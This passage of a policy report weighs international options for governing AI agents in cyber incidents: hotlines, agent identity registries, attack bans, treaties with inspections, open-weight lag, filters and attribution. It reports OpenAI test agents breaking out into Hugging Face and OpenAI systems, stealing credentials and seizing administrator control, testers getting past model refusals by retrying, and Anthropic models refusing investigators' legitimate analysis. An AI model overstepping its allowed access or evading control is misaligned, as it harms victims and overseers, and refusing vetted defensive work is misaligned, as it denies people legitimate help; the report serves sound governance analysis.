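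Other Council members were divided too. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the session, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and wanted international talks to proceed by consensus. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. He would face the same objections there, because Russia and the United States are both members.

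### What states have accepted

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents did most of their damage at Hugging Face. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Guterres told delegates safety "travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Without such agreement, he said, incompatible rules would raise costs and protect nobody. The meeting was for discussion, and countries made no binding commitments. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

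The G7, a group of rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced a code of conduct for AI developers, and since 2025 companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it. The process took up agents in 2026. A few like-minded governments can agree on guidance quickly, but the code is voluntary and China is not in the G7.

States have also written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The United States, Britain and the EU were among its first signatories in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt their national security activities. It therefore provides principles that could apply to agents, but no emergency contact and no limit on state hacking.

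The most specific development is between the United States and China. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, each government published a text announcing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet, and *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026) reproduces a summary of the Chinese release.

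The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement on military decisions. No written statement released after the talks mentioned it.

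| Point | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by the end of November | Both governments' September texts |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' September texts |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" | The White House fact sheet; the Chinese release, as Global Times gives it in English, says "artificial intelligence" |
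| Jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI | The Chinese foreign minister's account in September |
| The need for "joint guardrails" | Trump's account in November |
| Keeping AI "always under human control" | China's account in November |
| Involving people in all military decisions made with AI | Bessent's account in November |

The foreign minister's account comes from Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Even if one government's account of a private conversation is accurate, the other government can later deny it or say it meant something else, so only the first two points in the table are a firm basis for further work.

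Both US-China commitments on AI lack detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident, and that it remained unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the US had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. A separate agreement may be just as useful. The two militaries will sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to China's foreign ministry, as reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). If an agent got into a military network, officers might use that military channel first.

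### Four kinds of agreement

The proposals would require very different things of governments. The times in the table are rough estimates based on how long earlier agreements took.

| Agreement | What each state would have to do | How soon it could work | Harm it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Answer at any hour and share what it knows | Within months | An accident that looks like an attack |
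| Mutual recognition of agent identities | Supervise its own registries, accept approved foreign ones and pass on complaints | Two to four years among friendly countries | Ordinary harm by an agent whose owner is abroad |
| Ban on certain attacks | Give up some of its own cyber operations | About a year as a joint declaration, longer as a treaty | Deliberate attacks by states |
| Treaty with inspections | Limit its developers and let outsiders check them | At least two years, more likely five to ten | Dangerous development in any member country |

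### A hotline for incidents

A hotline is the least demanding kind of agreement. The two governments name offices that are always staffed and agree on what they will report and how to confirm that a message is genuine. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their hotline agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the line was working by the end of August.

Suppose a Chinese power company finds an agent in its control systems, and Beijing asks Washington whether a US agency sent it and, if not, who did. Washington might not know yet. In July, OpenAI needed a week after the worst of the Hugging Face intrusion to trace it to its own test. To make the hotline useful, each government would have to require its developers to report a runaway agent within hours, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days.

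China might also suspect that an innocent explanation was a cover story. Once the US government had found the developer, it could announce that the company would stop the agent at 4:30. If the activity in the power company's systems ended at 4:30, China could see that the US government had found the source and wanted to stop it. This would be more convincing than a statement alone, though it would not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

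A hotline can't make the other side answer or act. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to discuss cyber incidents over their existing link for nuclear risks. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. Russia received the message but denied any interference. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel will face the same test the first time an incident embarrasses one of the governments.

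### Recognising each other's agent identities

Under mutual recognition, each government would supervise the registries that issue agent identities in its own country and accept identities from approved registries abroad. Electronic passports already work this way. The issuing country signs the data on the chip, and border officers elsewhere check the signature with that country's public key. Many countries share these keys through a directory run by the UN's aviation agency.

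The Japanese parts company could then check an identity from an American registry as easily as one from Japan. The agreement could also require every registry to pass urgent complaints to the agent's provider within a set time, such as an hour.

But the weakest country would again be a problem, because a registry that issued identities without checks could supply them to anyone in any member country. Members would need a way to remove such a registry from the approved list, and rivals might suspect each other of doing so for political reasons. The EU passed a law on recognising members' electronic IDs in 2014, but recognition became mandatory only in 2018, even though the members already shared a court and a market. Agent identities are also less mature than those IDs were, and China has adopted its own standard while NIST is still working on one. An agreement between Japan and Europe therefore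 seems much more likely soon than one that includes both the United States and China.

Spies and criminals would not register, so mutual recognition would do nothing about deliberate attacks. It would be most useful for the many disputes too small to reach foreign ministers.

### A ban on certain attacks

The United States and China have agreed on a narrow limit before. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A joint declaration against autonomous attacks on critical infrastructure could be equally short and would not need a new organisation.

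Governments negotiating a ban on autonomous attacks would first disagree about what "autonomous" means. Even in the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude, people chose the targets. If the ban covered only attacks without any human decision, a government could avoid it by having an officer press a button at the start. If it required a person to approve every step, it would forbid many operations that states already run, and governments could not easily tell from outside whether others were complying.

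Negotiators could avoid this by banning attacks on hospitals or power grids by any method. But the UN already has voluntary norms against damaging critical infrastructure in violation of international law, and they have not ended the suspicion. In 2024, US agencies said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had hidden in American energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. China denied this, and in October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of attacking its national time service. A ban on attacks would not clearly cover hackers who have entered a power grid's systems but not yet disrupted them.

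A promise to prevent loss of control might be easier to keep, because it also protects the attacker. In 2017, malicious software spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The US and British governments attribute it to Russia's military, but it hit Russian companies too. The United States and China could promise not to release an agent that spreads to new networks without a person's approval or that its operators can't stop. Neither would have to give up spying, and each would be safer from its own mistakes.

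### A treaty with inspections

A treaty could set common limits on how companies develop and test dangerous agents, and let inspectors check that members enforce them. Of the four designs, it comes closest to the enforcement that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* demands, and it is the only one that would apply to developers before their agents do harm. It would also require the most from governments, which would have to give outsiders some access to their most valuable companies and perhaps to secret military work. It is also unclear whether inspectors could detect violations.

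The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections, took more than a decade to negotiate. States signed it in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. With the same delay, an AI treaty signed in 2027 would come into force in 2031, and any technical limits in its text would probably be out of date by then. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from completing an attack on a weakly defended test network to breaking into a hardened one.

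The Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer is a more encouraging precedent. Countries signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. Its members can tighten the limits on listed substances by a vote, without each country having to ratify the change. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to update its tests and thresholds. There are only a few leading AI developers, just as only a few companies made those chemicals. But chemical companies could switch to selling substitute refrigerants, while no AI developer has a safer product that does everything its most capable agents do.

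Winning political support for a treaty is likely to take longer than drafting it. A treaty on frontier development that left out either the United States or China would fail to cover about half of the companies it was meant for. In the United States, the president would have to support the treaty, and then two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it.

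## Whether the rules could reach the agents that cause harm

Licences, agent identities, shutdown orders and treaties work only if someone can find the people behind an agent and make them comply. An attacker may run a downloaded model that no company can switch off. A victim may never learn whose agent broke in, and a government may be unable to check whether another government is keeping its treaty commitments. People who disagree about the rules often disagree about how serious these problems are, and better evidence could settle part of that disagreement.

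### How far behind open-weight models are

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The lag is the time since a closed model first reached Kimi's score on a general index of AI ability. It was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

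The gap seems to be wider for hacking. On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months on its *Open-weight models* page. The leading open model was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights, so the estimate may already be out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills similar to those of a closed model from February.

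If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, by about the middle of 2027 anyone could download a model able to break into the institute's Zero Energy network. This is a projection, and AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that closed ones had made in April.

The safeguards in open models do little to slow an attacker. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Price is no obstacle either, since one long run against a simulated company network cost AISI about $85 with a closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

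A downloaded model therefore weakens every proposal in some way. A criminal who runs one won't register it, sign its requests or keep accurate logs, and no developer can stop that copy. But this objection applies mostly to deliberate attacks. The test agents that broke into real systems in 2026 belonged to a few known organisations, and rules for developers could have applied to all of them.

### What a few months are worth

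Defenders with early access to a closed model can use the delay to fix flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it got access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. With a six-month lead, Mozilla would fix about 180 security bugs at its old pace, or more than 2,500 at April's pace if Firefox has that many left to find.

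But published fixes also help attackers, even those with weaker models. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla could recover some of its lead by sending out fixes sooner after publishing them.

By early November, the Linux project had just fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, but British officials had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly found flaws (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using agents, but these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. A delay of several months seems to help an organisation a lot if it installs updates within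 days, but it does very little for one that has ignored the same weakness for years.

Developers of open models can add to the delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is short, but a rule can affect every copy of a model only until its weights are released. The leading open models come from Chinese companies, so a US licence could not have delayed them. Limits on such releases would need the Chinese government's agreement.

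### Hosts, cloud companies and payment networks

Even after a model's weights are public, a government can regulate the companies an attacker needs. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, or weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would still take up 1.5 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 47 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Most criminals would have to rent machines that large from a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and disconnect one after a complaint.

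This advantage may not last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Attackers can also rent computing power under a stolen name, or from hosts in a country where providers don't check who their customers are.

Some attackers use only hosted models, through illegally resold access. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service that claimed to have its own model, relied partly on commercial models with their safeguards broken. The commercial providers can cut off such customers if they notice them.

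Payment networks can reach criminals who want money. In the JadePuffer attack, a single hacker used agents for most of a ransomware operation, including negotiating with the victim (Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026)). He still needed a way to collect and spend a ransom. Junk email offers a good precedent. In 2011 researchers bought goods advertised in spam and found that a few banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software on offer. Pressure on those banks hurt the sellers more than blocking their websites did. However, ransomware gangs prefer cryptocurrency, and spies don't need money from their victims.

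| Point of control | Whom it can reach | How an attacker avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Company offering a hosted model | Its customers, including those using resold access | Downloads a model |
| Cloud or hosting company | People who rent machines for a large model | Uses a false name, a lenient host or a smaller model at home |
| Payment network or crypto exchange | Criminals who need to collect or spend money | Uses private wallets, or wants secrets instead of money |
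| The targeted organisation | Every attacker | Finds a weakness it has not fixed |

None of these can replace the others, but cloud companies look like the most useful addition to what governments already do, at least while the best open models are too big for a home computer. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have reached a gloomier conclusion, that nobody can keep strong hacking tools away from criminals any longer. Even if that is right, it may still be possible to make using those tools slower and riskier.

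Investigators could answer much of this question by sorting a year of serious attacks by whether the agent ran on a hosted account, resold access, a rented machine or the attacker's own hardware. If the first three made up most of the total, rules for companies would reach most attackers, but if most agents ran on attackers' own hardware, the money would be better spent on defence. Britain's cyber agency has named several of these routes but has not said how common each one is.

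### What a filter does to honest users

Model providers and hosts also need a way to tell hostile agents from honest ones, which is harder because hostile agents are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company handles a million agent sessions a day and one in a thousand is hostile. If its filter catches 95% of the hostile sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will block 950 hostile sessions and 9,990 honest ones each day.

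Of the 1,000 hostile sessions, the filter stops 950. Of the 999,000 honest ones, it blocks 9,990. The company therefore blocks about 10.5 honest sessions for each hostile one it stops. The general formula is

honest sessions blocked per hostile session stopped = f(1 − p) / (c × p)

where p is the share of sessions that are hostile, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of honest sessions that it blocks by mistake. Catching every hostile session would only lower the result from 10.5 to 10. Halving the mistakes would halve it. If only one session in ten thousand were hostile, the same filter would block about 105 honest sessions for each hostile one.

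Registration changes the calculation because the company can treat registered agents differently from unregistered ones. Suppose 90% of honest sessions come from registered agents. Some hostile sessions will too, because attackers hijack registered agents or register under false names.

| Policy | Honest sessions blocked | Hostile sessions stopped | Honest blocked per hostile stopped | Hostile sessions that get through |
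|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter everyone | 9,990 | 950 | 10.5 | 50 |
| Filter only unregistered agents; 10% of hostile sessions are registered | 999 | 855 | 1.2 | 145 |
| Filter only unregistered agents; 50% of hostile sessions are registered | 999 | 475 | 2.1 | 525 |
| Turn away every unregistered agent; 10% of hostile sessions are registered | 99,900 | 900 | 111 | 100 |

Under the second policy, false alarms fall by 90%, but almost three times as many hostile sessions get through. Attackers would notice and try harder to get registered, which would move the company towards the results in the third row. Turning away all unregistered agents is by far the worst policy for honest users. A sensible compromise would be to filter unregistered agents fully and check registered ones at random.

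Filters can do harm when they mistake legitimate security work for an attack. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work when Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the July attack, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration could prevent such refusals for vetted defenders. But Frank Teruel of the security firm Arkose Labs points out in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) that copies of a model that people have already downloaded will never have a filter.

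### Finding out whose agent it was

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI named its own models as the source. Despite its detailed records, Hugging Face could not tell whether the attacker was using an open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards broken. One clue was that the intruder was looking through cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human thief could sell, co-founder Thomas Wolf said, according to Tom's Hardware.

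On 20 July OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made contact to have the credentials cancelled, and only then discovered that it was responsible for the attack.

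Requiring agents to have an identity would have changed little, because the agents got in through software flaws and other people's credentials. Logs could have helped more if someone had compared them sooner. If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI a list of suspicious accounts and server names when the two were in contact on 17 July, and OpenAI had searched its logs for them, they might have found the match three days earlier. That would have been too late to prevent most of the damage at Hugging Face, but it might have ended the test before 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of more of OpenAI's internal systems.

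That suggests a rule that would take little effort to follow. A victim could send such a list to every large developer, and each would have to search its logs within a day. The rule would be most useful for accidents, since an honest developer has no reason to ignore a match in its own logs.

When several companies' agents are involved, attribution can fail even if everyone is honest. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine in *How to Count AIs* a household that lets an agent improve its internet connection. The agent calls on others, and together they route traffic through the neighbours' networks, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. When the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and no company recognises the agent that approved the change. Tang and Saadé want records of where each agent came from, what it was allowed to do and how authority passed from one agent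 to the next. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that today's protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it.

A hostile operator would keep no such records, or forge them. He could run an open-weight model, leaving no provider with a log of his instructions, and send his traffic through strangers' accounts, as OpenAI's agents did without any plan to frame anyone. His tools would reveal little about who he was. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX, the attack program reportedly behind an October intrusion at the European Commission. The National Cyber Security Centre considers agents that use such tools noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), but detecting an attack doesn't identify the attacker.

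Investigators would have to rely on evidence from rented machines, payments, mistakes and informants, as they did before AI agents. That takes much longer than five days. The US and British governments took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for the destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Anthropic could link the 2025 spying campaign to China partly because the attackers used its hosted service, where it could see their requests.

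*Law at the Speed of AI* reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one at Hugging Face. The state knew whom to sue largely because OpenAI had come forward. Nobody counts unexplained incidents, so it is hard to estimate how many similar cases have no defendant.

An exercise with staged attacks would give better evidence. Organisers could launch a hundred intrusions by AI agents against volunteer companies, with some operators cooperating with investigators and others trying to hide. Only half of the investigators would get the proposed identities and logs. The results should include how often each group accused the wrong party, since a quick but wrong accusation between states could be dangerous. If the records helped only when operators cooperated, they would still be useful for investigating accidents, but governments should not expect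 them to deter spies.

### What one government could check about another

States face a harder version of the same problem, because a government that breaks an agreement can control the evidence.

| Evidence | What an outsider could confirm | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Who is on the list and, with a public tamper-evident record, when entries changed | Agents that nobody registered |
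| Activity logs | That nobody has altered the entries since a certain date | Actions that nobody recorded, and logs that the state won't open |
| Data centres | Roughly how much computing power a site has, from its buildings, power supply and chips | What the chips are working on |
| Incident reports | Whether they match what victims abroad recorded | Incidents with no foreign victim, or that nobody noticed |

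Data centres are the easiest to see, but inspectors there could check a limit on training much more easily than a ban on attacks. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to conceal completely. Breaking into the Zero Energy network cost $168, and no inspector could pick out a job that small among a data centre's ordinary work.

Incident reports have a different advantage because a foreign victim holds half of the evidence. A government could compare the accounts and addresses in its own companies' reports with those that another country's victims had recorded, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face did. Using a technique called private set intersection, the two governments could find the items that appear on both of their lists without showing each other the rest. But either could leave items off its list, and heavy penalties for incidents would give companies a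 reason not to report them.

### What older systems suggest

Web certificates show how outsiders can keep watch on a registry. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site for an address. Dozens of organisations around the world issue them, and a few browser makers decide which issuers to trust. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch issuer DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to spy on Google users, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. Since 2018 Google's Chrome has required new certificates to appear in public logs, so anyone can look for false ones issued in their name.

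This works because an issuer that loses the browsers' trust loses its business. Agent registries could publish similar logs, and large websites could refuse identities from a careless registry wherever it is based. But a criminal can still get a genuine certificate for his own site, and a state can leave the system, as Russia began to do in 2022 when it set up an issuer that the main Western browsers don't trust.

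Anti-money-laundering rules come closer to checking governments. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and the Financial Action Task Force sends assessors from other countries to examine how well each member enforces these rules. If a country does badly, the task force puts it on a public list, and foreign banks become more cautious about dealing with it. Many governments have changed their laws for fear of losing access to foreign banks. Arbel and colleagues compare tying an agent's actions to a person with requiring banks to identify their customers.

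However, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. Criminals hide behind shell companies and people who lend their names, and they would do the same when renting computers. Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and migrants' money-transfer businesses because checking the accounts cost more than the accounts earned. Requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are would probably catch some attackers and shut out some harmless users in poorer countries. The greatest benefit might be better evidence after an attack, because even a customer who gives a false name leaves a payment and an address to investigate.

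The Budapest Convention on cybercrime is useful mainly because it helps countries act quickly. Its members agree on a common set of computer crimes and run round-the-clock contact points. They can also ask one another to have a company preserve data before a court decides whether the company must hand it over. Early preservation would be valuable in cases involving agents, since a provider might delete a log within weeks while lawyers argued about jurisdiction.

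Getting the preserved data is slower. The convention's committee found in 2014 that requests for evidence usually took six to 24 months. Members can refuse requests that they think threaten their sovereignty or security, and non-members such as Russia and China don't have to answer them under the convention. The convention was built to help police find private offenders, not to check whether governments attack each other. It would therefore work far better against a criminal with a rented machine in Romania than against a military unit in any country.

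These three systems rely on banks, browser makers or police that want to keep working with their counterparts abroad. A state's own hackers don't need that cooperation, so similar rules could plausibly cover commercial agents but not most of the agents that governments run in secret.

Friendly governments could test how much inspections would add. Britain, for example, could run a forbidden agent test among ordinary work in one of its data centres, and American inspectors could look for it with only the access that a proposed treaty would allow. Repeated trials would show how often the inspectors found the test and how many trade secrets they saw while looking. If they usually missed it even when the host was friendly, a treaty that relied on inspecting a rival would offer little protection.
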